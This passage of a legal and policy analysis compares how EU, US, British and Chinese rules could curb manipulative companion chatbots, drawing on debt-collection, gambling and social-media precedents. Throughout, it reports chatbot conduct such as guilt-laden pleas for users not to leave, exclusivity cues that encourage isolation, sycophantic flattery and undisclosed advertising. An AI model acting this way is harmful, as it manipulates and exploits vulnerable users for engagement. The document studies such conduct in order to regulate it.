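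Undue influence requires the trader to exploit a position of power, and an operator would object that it has no power over someone who can close the app. The argument about misfortune might be stronger. Suppose the user confided in the second week that a parent had died, and the pleas began to mention it. The operator would then have exploited a grave misfortune, if what its software has stored counts as something the company knows.

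The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. The chatbot's plea is very similar, except that the chatbot asks the user to stay rather than to buy.

#### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Paragraph 1(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, or with that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques lead people into a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Paragraph 1(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities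 due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Neither ban is limited to commercial decisions, and both apply whether distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. Teo and colleagues argue that the Act fits companion chatbots poorly because of the timing, intent and relational character of the harm they cause. The Act handles timing somewhat better than this suggests, since its preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. Its phrase "purposefully manipulative" is hard to apply to a chatbot's plea that no person wrote, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider having planned it.

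The requirement of significant harm is the bigger obstacle. Forty minutes of unwanted conversation would not meet it, and the trials found no such harm in the average adult. A regulator would need evidence that particular users had suffered such harm. Paragraph 1(b) also does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, so it may not cover a lonely adult, although it covers a lonely 14-year-old because of age.

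Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, says the prohibitions were not designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) notes that the Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only biometric data, such as a face or voice, so they do not apply to a companion that infers from typed messages that its user is sad. The article also criticises the Act's prohibitions for focusing on workplaces and schools, but this is true only of the ban on emotion recognition. The bans on manipulation and exploitation also apply at home.

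### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would fill several of these gaps. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission says the old framework dates from before the attention economy. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

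*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 3(3) of the draft act makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which would include staying in a chat. Article 10 borrows much of the DSA's ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces and extends it to every trader with an online interface, so a companion app could no longer escape the ban by showing that its chats are private.

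The draft also has a blacklist of ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The second seems to cover a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay every night for a month, but that depends on what counts as one decision. If each goodnight is a new decision, one plea per night is never a repeated attempt. If the user has made a single decision to stop chatting at bedtime, the 29 pleas after the first are all repeats. A regulator who wants to cover this case should specify which reading applies.

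Article 17 addresses addictive features, including autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions. According to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaked draft, the AI interactions are those in which a system simulates a personal relationship to keep people engaged. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

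For adults, however, the main duty under Article 17 is to provide an off switch. The chatbot could keep pleading every night until the user found and used the setting. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls that frustrate people and discredit the law. She reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of what users in general want.

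An off switch could also let operators defend the pleas by arguing that users who left them on had accepted them, even though few users of companion chatbots customise the personality they start with. Domínguez de Olazábal wants lawmakers to clarify whether a feature covered by Article 17 can still be unlawful manipulation under the other articles. For the nightly plea, this may matter more than the switch, because Article 10 would forbid the plea outright if it counted as manipulation.

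The draft also rewords the test for vulnerable consumers so that it would cover, besides disability, age and credulity, a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair someone's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Bereavement would probably qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal lists loneliness and exhaustion among the everyday states that change how people respond to commercial pressure.

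The Commission has also begun to assign a monetary value to lost time. It estimates that the rules would save consumers €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035, or €13.7 billion a year once lost time is included. If the two figures are comparable, time accounts for more than a third of the annual total. Although an estimate in an impact assessment does not make lost time a legal injury, it weakens the argument that consumers lose nothing in a free conversation.

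Several laws already address manipulation, but they can all fail to cover an ordinary adult's private chat with a chatbot. For chatbots, the Digital Fairness Act would therefore duplicate existing rules less than industry critics suggest. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out their objection for a technology trade association.

### A screen and a conversation

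Applied to an adult on a free app, the tests give roughly these answers:

| Law | Commercial decision? | Material distortion? | Substantial injury? | Could the user avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception | Staying is enough | Only if the user believes the plea | No separate proof needed | Not part of the test |
| FTC unfairness | Not required | Not required | Doubtful | Probably, which defeats the claim |
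| California privacy law | Only choices about data | Plausible | Not required | Not part of the test |
| DSA Article 25 | Not required | Plausible, but private chats fall outside | Not required | Not part of the test |
| 2005 directive | Staying probably counts | Arguable, especially as an aggressive practice | Not required | Relevant only to freedom of choice |
| AI Act Article 5(1)(a) | Any decision counts | Arguable | Significant harm unlikely | Relevant only to informed choice |
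| Draft Digital Fairness Act | Staying counts | Arguable | Not required | Off switch required for some features |

The 2005 directive is the best existing law for the case, but it has weaknesses concerning proof. Amazon's cancellation pages were much the same for everyone, so an investigator could take screenshots, count the clicks and compare how many people gave up on cancelling under different versions. A chatbot, however, generates a new reply to each goodbye. It may plead with a user to stay on Monday, say "sleep well" to the same user on Tuesday, and never plead with another user at all.

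A chatbot's responses vary, which makes it harder to establish what the practice is. Even the apps that De Freitas and colleagues found to be manipulative did not respond manipulatively every time. If a chatbot only occasionally pleads with users to stay, its operator could call those pleas stray errors. A regulator could answer that a steady rate across thousands of users is a feature of the product, but it would need a large sample to show that rate, and a handful of complaints with screenshots would not be enough.

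Responsibility is also harder to trace. Someone at Amazon designed the cancellation pages, whereas nobody designed a plea that emerged in training. The European tests partly avoid this problem by looking at effects, but it returns when the regulator orders a remedy. A company can quickly redesign a button and check that the new one works, but to show that its chatbot has stopped pleading, it has to run many tests and repeat them for every new version of the model.

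Goodbyes are among the easier cases because the user has announced a decision, so a court can compare what they wanted with what happened next. An exclusivity cue, by contrast, may arrive when the user is not deciding anything. If the user sees less of their friends three months later, it is unclear which decision the chatbot distorted, or when. The European consumer tests all depend on a link between a practice and a decision, so they are likely to miss gradual changes in what someone wants. American unfairness law does not require a decision, but it requires a serious injury that the user could not avoid.

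### Advertising inside companion chats

Existing law fits much better when a companion chatbot sells something. Suppose it replies to "goodnight" by recommending a brand of sleeping pill, without mentioning that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation, and the user buys the pills. The purchase is clearly a commercial decision, the hidden payment distorts it, and the injury is the money spent. People also can't easily avoid an advertisement they don't recognise as one. Hiding commercial intent can already be misleading under the 2005 directive, and the FTC treats disguised advertising as deceptive.

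Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, argues more broadly that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotion in companion apps and keep commercial and non-commercial conversation firmly apart. Companion apps invite people to treat the conversation as a relationship, so users reasonably assume that no one is selling to them during it, and undisclosed promotion exploits the resulting trust. Figueroa accepts that the economic damage from any one advertisement is likely to look trivial, but argues that the practice as a whole is harmful, both through the money it moves and through its effect on conversation.

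The case against hidden advertisements is strong because people are poor at noticing when a chatbot steers them, as the watchdog experiment showed. A labelled advertisement might satisfy existing disclosure rules and still exploit the user's affection, for instance if the companion said it would be hurt by a refusal. It is harder to separate commercial from non-commercial talk. The nightly plea promotes only the app itself, yet the operator may earn money from every extra minute. Defining commercial talk as anything that raises revenue would cover most of what a companion is designed to do, while limiting it to paid promotion would exclude the plea. The narrower definition is the workable one for a regulator, who can enforce it as an output rule because a single undisclosed advertisement is enough for a breach.

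## Consumer rules that judge repeated conduct

A debt collector who phones someone thirty times in a week may be harassing them, even if each call would be acceptable on its own. The U.S. Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids collectors to call repeatedly with intent to annoy or harass. Gambling regulators and, more recently, social media regulators have also had to deal with conduct that causes harm through repetition. Their methods differ a lot, and some would suit chatbots much better than others.

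### Seven calls in seven days

Regulation F, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) brought into force in November 2021, added numerical limits to the 1977 ban. Under the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, courts presume that a collector has broken the ban if it calls someone about a particular debt more than seven times in seven days, or calls again within seven days of speaking to them about it. If the collector stays within both limits, courts presume that it has complied. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), the count excludes calls that never connect and calls made within a week of the person agreeing to them. The content of the calls does not affect the count. Obscene language falls under a separate ban, which a single voicemail can break.

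Either side can rebut the presumption. Seven calls in a single day are within the limit, but making them so close together counts against the collector, as does calling someone who has asked not to be contacted. A collector that has exceeded the limit can point out, for example, that it was calling straight back after the line dropped during settlement talks. The ban requires intent, which would be hard to prove without a written record, so anyone challenging a collector that stayed within the limits may assume that it intended the natural consequences of its actions.

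A debt collector that stays within the call limit can still violate the general ban on conduct that naturally results in harassment. The CFPB gives the example of a collector that makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several unsolicited emails. The calls are within the limit, and the emails alone would be lawful, but together they probably amount to harassment.

This structure would help with the hypothetical limit of 4 exclusivity cues per 100 messages, which an operator could meet by keeping its chatbot at 3.9. A regulator could presume that a rate of 3.9 is lawful but let a user rebut the presumption by showing that the cues came in a burst just after a bereavement. Operators would know roughly what was allowed, but they would still take a risk if they treated the limit as a target.

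The numerical limit is harder to transfer to chatbots. Counting phone calls takes no judgment, but deciding whether a message is an exclusivity cue does. Users also start most chats themselves, whereas debt collectors make the calls that the limit covers. The closest equivalent to an unwanted call is a re-engagement prompt sent to someone who has closed the app. The operator's servers log each prompt, so a regulator could, without reading any conversations, presume a breach after, say, three unanswered prompts in a week. Such a limit would not be unreasonable, since Meta's proactive chatbots reportedly stop after one ignored follow-up.

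In NCLC (2022), an evaluation by the National Consumer Law Center, consumer advocates reported that most collectors seemed to be obeying the call limits. They found it hard to be sure, because people often ignore unknown numbers and because the limit applies to each account separately. A collector with five of someone's debts could make 35 calls a week and still be presumed to comply. Many advocates also noticed more emails and texts, which don't count towards the limit. The limit may not have caused that increase, since Regulation F also gave collectors clearer rules for electronic messages. Still, a limit that covered only a chatbot's notifications would give operators a reason to send emails instead, and a regulator would need something like the CFPB's general ban to deal with those emails.

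### Signs of harm in online gambling

The Gambling Commission, which licenses online gambling firms in Great Britain, requires them to monitor customers for signs of harm from the moment they open an account. The indicators must include how much customers spend, their patterns of spending, how long they gamble, how they behave while gambling, whether they contact the firm themselves, and whether they use tools such as deposit limits. The Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* says that the greater the harm a firm identifies, the more important it is to act quickly. Firms must also stop marketing to customers who show strong signs of harm, though each firm decides what counts as a strong sign.

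The customer's behaviour triggers this duty, whether or not the firm has done anything wrong. That would suit cases like the woman who came to depend on Lexa. Most of the indicators have counterparts in chatbot use, such as long sessions at night, a sudden increase in use, spending on virtual gifts, or setting a time limit and then removing it. An operator could measure all of these from usage records, but it would have to read messages to notice when a user says they want to stop.

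Under earlier versions of the duty, the Commission has punished firms that ignored obvious signs. In August 2022, Entain agreed to pay £17 million for failures that included contacting an online customer only once, by chat, though the customer deposited £230,845 over 18 months and often gambled through the night. In March 2023, William Hill's companies agreed to pay £19.2 million, partly because they had let a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks.

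These cases show that a regulator can reconstruct a pattern from a company's records and penalise the company for failing to respond, but they don't show whether responding helps. A firm can build an impressive compliance record by sending thousands of warning emails without anyone gambling less. The research organisation GREO notes that the requirements introduced in 2019 put more emphasis on assessing whether each contact had worked for the customer, which at least makes it possible to find out.

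Judging vulnerability has been difficult even in an industry where the main harm is easy to see. According to the law firm Harris Hagan, the Commission announced a delay in September 2022 to the requirement that firms consider what makes a customer vulnerable, which had been due to start that month. The current guidance took effect in October 2023. The Commission has since added a fixed trigger that requires firms to check for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy, once a customer's net deposits pass a monthly threshold, which has been £150 since February 2025.

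Money lost to a gambling firm is part of the harm, but three hours with a chatbot may be time well spent, so indicators based on time would produce many false alarms. For example, a chatbot might have a million users, 1% of whom are overreliant. If its indicators flag 80% of those 10,000 people and wrongly flag 5% of everyone else, only about one in seven of the 57,500 flagged users will be overreliant.

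With odds like these, the response has to do little harm to the other six. Cutting off the conversation would do too much. The ban on marketing would adapt well to chatbots. The operator would stop sending re-engagement prompts to the users it had flagged, and a contented novelist who talks to a chatbot until 2 a.m. would barely notice the change.

### Feeds and rabbit holes

Social media is the closest of these industries to chatbots, and its regulators are still working out what to count. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) lists three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026: on addictive design in February, protection of minors in July and "rabbit holes" in November.

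The February findings concerned features such as infinite scroll, which the Commission thinks can push people into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The Commission also faulted TikTok for disregarding possible signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Both resemble the gambling indicators, and any chatbot operator could measure them. In July the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook, according to *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026).

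The November case comes closest to a pattern rule about content. TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a user has watched or liked. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this can be harmful when the "endless and repeated exposure" involves subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The problem is the accumulation of such videos, recommended because the user watched earlier ones, rather than any single video.

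The Commission expects TikTok to study and reduce the risk from repeated sad videos, then judges whether the company has done enough. It has not set a limit on how many such videos are acceptable. This avoids an arbitrary number and lets a regulator use the company's own research. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok's risk assessments had already identified some of the problems. But the process is slow. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission opened its investigation more than two years ago. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for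 binding design rules instead of minor adjustments.

These duties apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, so they would not cover most companion apps. But a similar duty for chatbots could require an operator to find out whether its model sends more exclusivity cues to people who respond to them, and to correct this if it does. No one would first have to decide how many cues are lawful.

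#### State limits on feeds and notifications

Several American states regulate design features instead. In 2024, California and New York passed laws restricting both "addictive feeds" and overnight notifications (midnight to 6 a.m.) for minors whose parents have not consented. In 2025, Virginia passed a law that by default limits under-16s to one hour a day on each social media app. Industry groups have challenged some of these laws on free-speech grounds.

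The California and New York laws define an "addictive" feed mainly by whether the platform uses information about the user to select posts, so a feed can qualify without anyone being addicted to it. This is a sensible way to separate personalised feeds from chronological ones, but every chatbot reply depends on what the user has typed, so the test would be meaningless for chatbots. Lawmakers could narrow the definition to information stored from earlier sessions, but that would target cross-session memory, which barely affected attachment in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. The laws' limits on night-time notifications would work for chatbots without rewriting.

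### One verdict and many settlements

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide whether platforms had harmed a young user through their design. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, blamed the platforms for a childhood addiction that she said had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because federal law protects platforms from liability for what other people post. ABC News reports in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) that the jury found negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

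No second verdict has followed in Los Angeles. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) explains that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with every company. Another trial, over the claims of two more teenagers, got as far as jury selection before Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled too, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. (The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October concerned misleading statements about privacy and hate speech, not addictive design.)

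The verdict is a weak guide to writing a rule. Jurors had to decide whether two companies were careless and whether this contributed to one woman's problems, but not how many hours of scrolling are too many or which feature caused the harm. A jury could decide similar questions about a companion chatbot, but other operators would learn little about what the limits are.

Meta's settlement with the states is much more specific. On August 26, during a separate trial in Oakland, the company agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Notifications stay off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. The settlement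 still needed court approval when the states announced it.

The limit will fall to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, so neither figure seems to be an estimate of when social media starts to harm a teenager. Meta says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The claim is self-interested, since Meta would like its rivals to face the same restrictions, but it is plausible, and it would also apply to a limit on one companion app among hundreds.

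The Illinois Attorney General says an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance with the settlement for five years. According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, the auditor can see raw data and internal documents and report concerns to the states, but its recommendations are mostly non-binding. They also quote privacy researcher Jennifer King, who points out that the settlement does not change infinite scroll. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes that some observers doubt the changes would have survived constitutional scrutiny if a court had imposed them.

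A chatbot operator could count minutes of use as easily as Meta does, and China already requires a reminder after two hours. But a chatbot can send many exclusivity cues in that time.

### From feeds to conversations

Set side by side, the precedents rely on quite different measures:

| Rule or case | What someone counts | Who counts it | What triggers a duty or breach | Closest measure for a chatbot |
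|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation F | Calls about one debt | The collector, with courts able to check | An eighth call in seven days, or a call too soon after a conversation | Unanswered re-engagement prompts |
| British gambling duty | Spending, time and behaviour | The gambling firm | Signs of harm, many of which the firm defines | Night use, sudden increases, removed limits |
| EU findings on TikTok | Repeated exposure, with no fixed number | TikTok, then the Commission | Failure to assess or reduce the risk | Whether cues increase for users who respond to them |
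| State feed laws | Mostly the hour of a notification | The platform | A minor's account without parental consent | Night-time notifications |
| Los Angeles verdict | Nothing in particular | A jury, after the event | Negligence that helped cause harm | The same question, one user at a time |
| Meta settlement | Minutes of use and time of day | Meta, with an auditor | Two hours' use, or midnight | Minutes of use |

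Any numbers these rules set apply to calls, pounds, minutes or hours of the day, not to messages with a particular meaning. A limit on exclusivity cues would therefore be new to consumer law rather than an ordinary extension of it. The TikTok case comes nearest, but a feed is easier to inspect because it selects from existing videos. An inspector can label a video once and count how many users received it, but would have to label every chatbot message separately.

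In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) divide the process behind both social media feeds and chatbots into four steps: the service observes what a user does, infers something about them, adapts what it presents, and learns from the response. A feed has to guess from clicks and viewing time that someone is sad, whereas a chatbot can ask them why and tailor its reply to the reason. They suggest that this tightens the feedback loop, especially where memory carries information between sessions or one assistant handles a person's work, shopping and relationships.

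They present this as a hypothesis. Their position paper contains no new data, and they warn repeatedly that similar mechanisms do not prove similar harm. Even the harm from social media varies. In one study they cite, social media use was linked to feeling better at the time for some adolescents and worse for others, with little or no link for the rest. The argument that chatbots must be harmful because feeds are harmful therefore relies on a conclusion that is still uncertain for feeds.

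Li and colleagues make a stronger case about evidence of safety. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because attention goes to catastrophes, single outputs or obvious incidents. Testing isolated replies therefore can't show that a chatbot is safe for months of use. A regulator could require operators of companion chatbots to test sustained use and state how long their tests lasted, without having to prove that any harm has occurred. Li and colleagues would scale such requirements to the product, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less testing than a permanent personal adviser. They also want users to be able to report a sequence of messages without picking out one offending sentence.

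They are sceptical of simple remedies. Limiting the length of conversations would not stop a chatbot from reusing what a user told it in confidence or endorsing everything the user believes. An assistant also should not start arguing whenever a conversation becomes repetitive, since research on social media found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

One of the Commission's proposed remedies for TikTok could backfire if applied to chatbots. Chan reports that the Commission wants the feed to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' explicit preferences. This is reasonable for videos, because people often watch things they would rather not see again. But a thumbs-up is also an explicit preference, and OpenAI's use of those ratings helped produce the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A chatbot rule could require operators to obey users' instructions, such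 as "stop asking me to stay", but it should not treat approval of a reply as evidence that it was good for the user.

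## What the new chatbot laws prohibit, provision by provision

Companion chatbot laws have to define kinds of conversation, whereas a regulator can count a debt collector's calls or a gambler's deposits without interpreting anyone's words. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of twelve American states. Three were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York added a second, much stricter law in October, and China's national rules have applied since July.

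IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes such bills as attempts "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship". The bills do address relationships, including flattery, romance, secrets and pleas to stay, but most of their prohibitions are output rules, which a single message can break. None of the bills sets a numerical limit on how often a chatbot may send a message that would be acceptable once.

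| Provision | Kind of rule | Does time or repetition matter? | Does it protect adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: no claims of human feelings or of a relationship with the user | Output | No | Only if the operator has not checked their age |
| New York: no flattery or sycophancy | Output | No | As above |
| New York: no use of personal matters from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago | Design feature | Yes, the age of the information | As above |
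| Washington: reasonable measures against eight manipulative techniques | Mostly output | Not expressly | No |
| Washington: reminders that the chatbot is not human | Design feature | Yes, length of use | Yes, every three hours; hourly for minors |
| Colorado: no points or rewards to encourage engagement | Design feature | Possibly, depending on the wording | No |
| Colorado: measures against statements that simulate emotional dependence | Output | No | No |
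| Colorado, Georgia, Oregon: further steps after repeated signs of crisis | Pattern, in the user's messages | Yes | Yes |
| California: break reminders every three hours | Design feature | Yes, length of use | No |
| China, Article 8: no excessive catering to users or inducing of dependence | Pattern, on the most natural reading | Probably | Yes |
| China, Article 10: dependence may not be a goal of the service | Design feature | No | Yes |
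| China, Article 14: no virtual relatives or partners | Design feature | No | No |
| China, Article 18: reminders for users who show signs of overdependence | Pattern, in the user's behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| China, Article 18: reminder after two hours | Design feature | Yes, length of use | Yes |
| China, Article 19: no obstructing a user who wants to leave | Output and design feature | No | Yes |
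| Australia: no sexual or self-harm material for children | Output | No | No |

### New York's twelve features

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits operators from offering any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to users who are under 18 or whose age they have not checked by an approved method. Nine of the twelve concern the content of messages. For example, the chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or encourage the user to keep secrets or withdraw from other people. The other three restrict memory, restrict the pursuit of engagement at the expense of safety, and let the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

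The statute classifies all of these as design features but defines them by what they do "at any point" in an interaction, so one message may be enough for a breach. If the user in the invented six-week case were 15, the operator would probably be in breach in week one, because "I think I get you in a way other people don't" implies a personal relationship. Under the invented limit of 4 cues per 100 messages, the operator would not be in breach until the end of week five.

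An operator could object that one stray sentence is not a design feature. The penalty depends partly on whether that objection succeeds. It is up to $25,000 per violation, and the statute does not specify whether a violation is a feature, a user or a message. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), in the version that the House amended in April, explicitly counted each unlawful output as a separate violation.

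New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill, Yanes (2026) in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) and LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions an unnamed news report of 1 June and suggests that the governor's approval memo might change the date. A memo can record an agreement to amend a law later, but only the legislature can amend it, so operators have to plan for January.

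#### Yesterday's confidences

The most unusual clause forbids a chatbot from using information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters if the user disclosed it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a girl mentions at breakfast that classmates are bullying her, closes the app and opens a new session at lunch, the chatbot may not bring it up. If she keeps the original session open, the chatbot may mention the bullying until the evening. The statute does not define a session, so without the twelve-hour limit an operator could evade the rule by never ending one.

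This clause comes closer than any other in these laws to regulating cross-session memory directly. An inspector could check it easily by sharing something personal from a test account on Monday and seeing whether the chatbot uses it on Tuesday. The clause includes a time limit, but it isn't a pattern rule, because a single message that uses something personal the user shared too long ago violates it, however kind the message is.

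The evidence for such a strict limit is thin, since ordinary memory barely affected attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Nobody has tested a chatbot that exploits confidences to prolong conversations, so legislators may have been right to worry about that, but they have also banned a lot of ordinary, useful memory. A dyslexic student who tells a chatbot that she needs short sentences has disclosed something about her health, so on a strict reading she would have to tell it again the next day.

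The clause could also interfere with safety. If a 16-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, a chatbot should take them into account when it answers him on Thursday, but the statute makes no exception for this. New York's older companion law, which the new one leaves intact, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. An operator might argue that the protocol is separate from the companion and may keep its own records. The attorney general could settle the matter by regulation. Any rule that depends on changes over several weeks needs the same exception, because nobody can respond to a pattern without some record of it.

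### Washington's eight techniques

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on the same day as New York's law. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, or directs its chatbot at minors, it must take "reasonable measures" against manipulative engagement techniques. The law lists eight:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
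- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner or building romantic bonds
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account
- outputs designed to promote isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
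- statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

These provisions accurately describe conduct that researchers have found, including exclusivity cues, re-engagement prompts and guilt-laden goodbyes. Nomi's "Wait, please don't go!" would fit the fourth almost exactly. But a single message can be an instance of any of them. Only "excessive" praise and "building" romantic bonds suggest an accumulation of conduct, and neither phrase specifies how much or over what period.

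How often a chatbot produces a prohibited message matters because the law requires operators to take "reasonable measures". An operator that tested for guilt-inducing pleas to stay and trained the model against them is not in breach if the chatbot still produces one in 100,000 goodbyes. If the rate is 1 in 3, the operator will struggle to defend its measures as reasonable. An enforcer would therefore often have to show a rate across many users, even though the law describes single messages. This standard is more forgiving than New York's "at any point" and probably fairer, since no operator can guarantee that a language model will never produce a particular kind of sentence. It also makes a case harder to prove from one family's screenshots.

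The word "designed" in the items on praise, isolation and breaks causes a different problem, because nobody at OpenAI designed GPT-4o's flattery in the ordinary sense. A court could read "designed to prolong use" as a description of how the words affect the reader. But if it required proof that someone at the company intended the effect, the three items would not cover most of what training produces by accident.

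The laws also have a gap where the experimental evidence is strongest. In the study by De Freitas and colleagues, the reply that delayed people's departure longest hinted at something worth staying for, without involving distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment. Washington's provision on discouraging breaks might cover it. New York's ban on "emotional appeals" probably would not, and its clause on engagement applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails.

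### Rewards in Colorado, reminders in California

Colorado's law, signed on 29 May 2026 and effective on 1 January 2027, requires operators to estimate users' ages. According to the act's official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators may not use points or rewards to encourage minors' engagement. For minors, they must also take technically feasible measures against sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence.

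The April version of the reward clause banned only rewards "at unpredictable intervals" that the operator intended to increase engagement. Slot machines also pay out at random. An inspector would have to watch several rewards to know that their timing was unpredictable, so this is one of the few clauses anywhere that a single event could not breach. The official summary does not mention the limit to unpredictable intervals. If the statute keeps that limit, the daily rewards that Rauh and colleagues found in companion apps remain lawful, because their timing is predictable.

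The April version also let minors control whether the chatbot retained information from earlier sessions. This is less restrictive than New York's approach to memory and fits the evidence better, because the dyslexic student could leave memory on.

The state's Department of Law has been drafting rules to implement the act. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the interim draft of 6 October kept the January start date, but that the attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted that promise written into the rules, along with a statement that "repeated" violations means systemic or uncorrected failures rather than isolated errors. If the department agreed, enforcement would depend more on patterns of conduct than the prohibitions do. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules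 at the same stage.

California's *SB 243*, an early but cautious law, defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a chatbot and should take a break. The law has no equivalent of Washington's eight techniques. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other encouragements to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed in 2025.

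A later California law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, instead requires developers to evaluate the dangers their chatbots pose to children, document what they did about them and undergo an independent audit, according to ABC News. This resembles the European approach to TikTok. A developer could not comply just by avoiding a list of phrases, though the law's effect depends largely on which risks the assessment has to consider.

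### China's broader duties

China's Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go further than any American law in that they protect adults and include several provisions on dependence itself. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) provides a full English translation. Article 2 limits the rules to services that simulate a human personality and offer "continuous emotional interaction", such as companionship or emotional support. It excludes customer service, work assistants and similar tools unless they involve such interaction.

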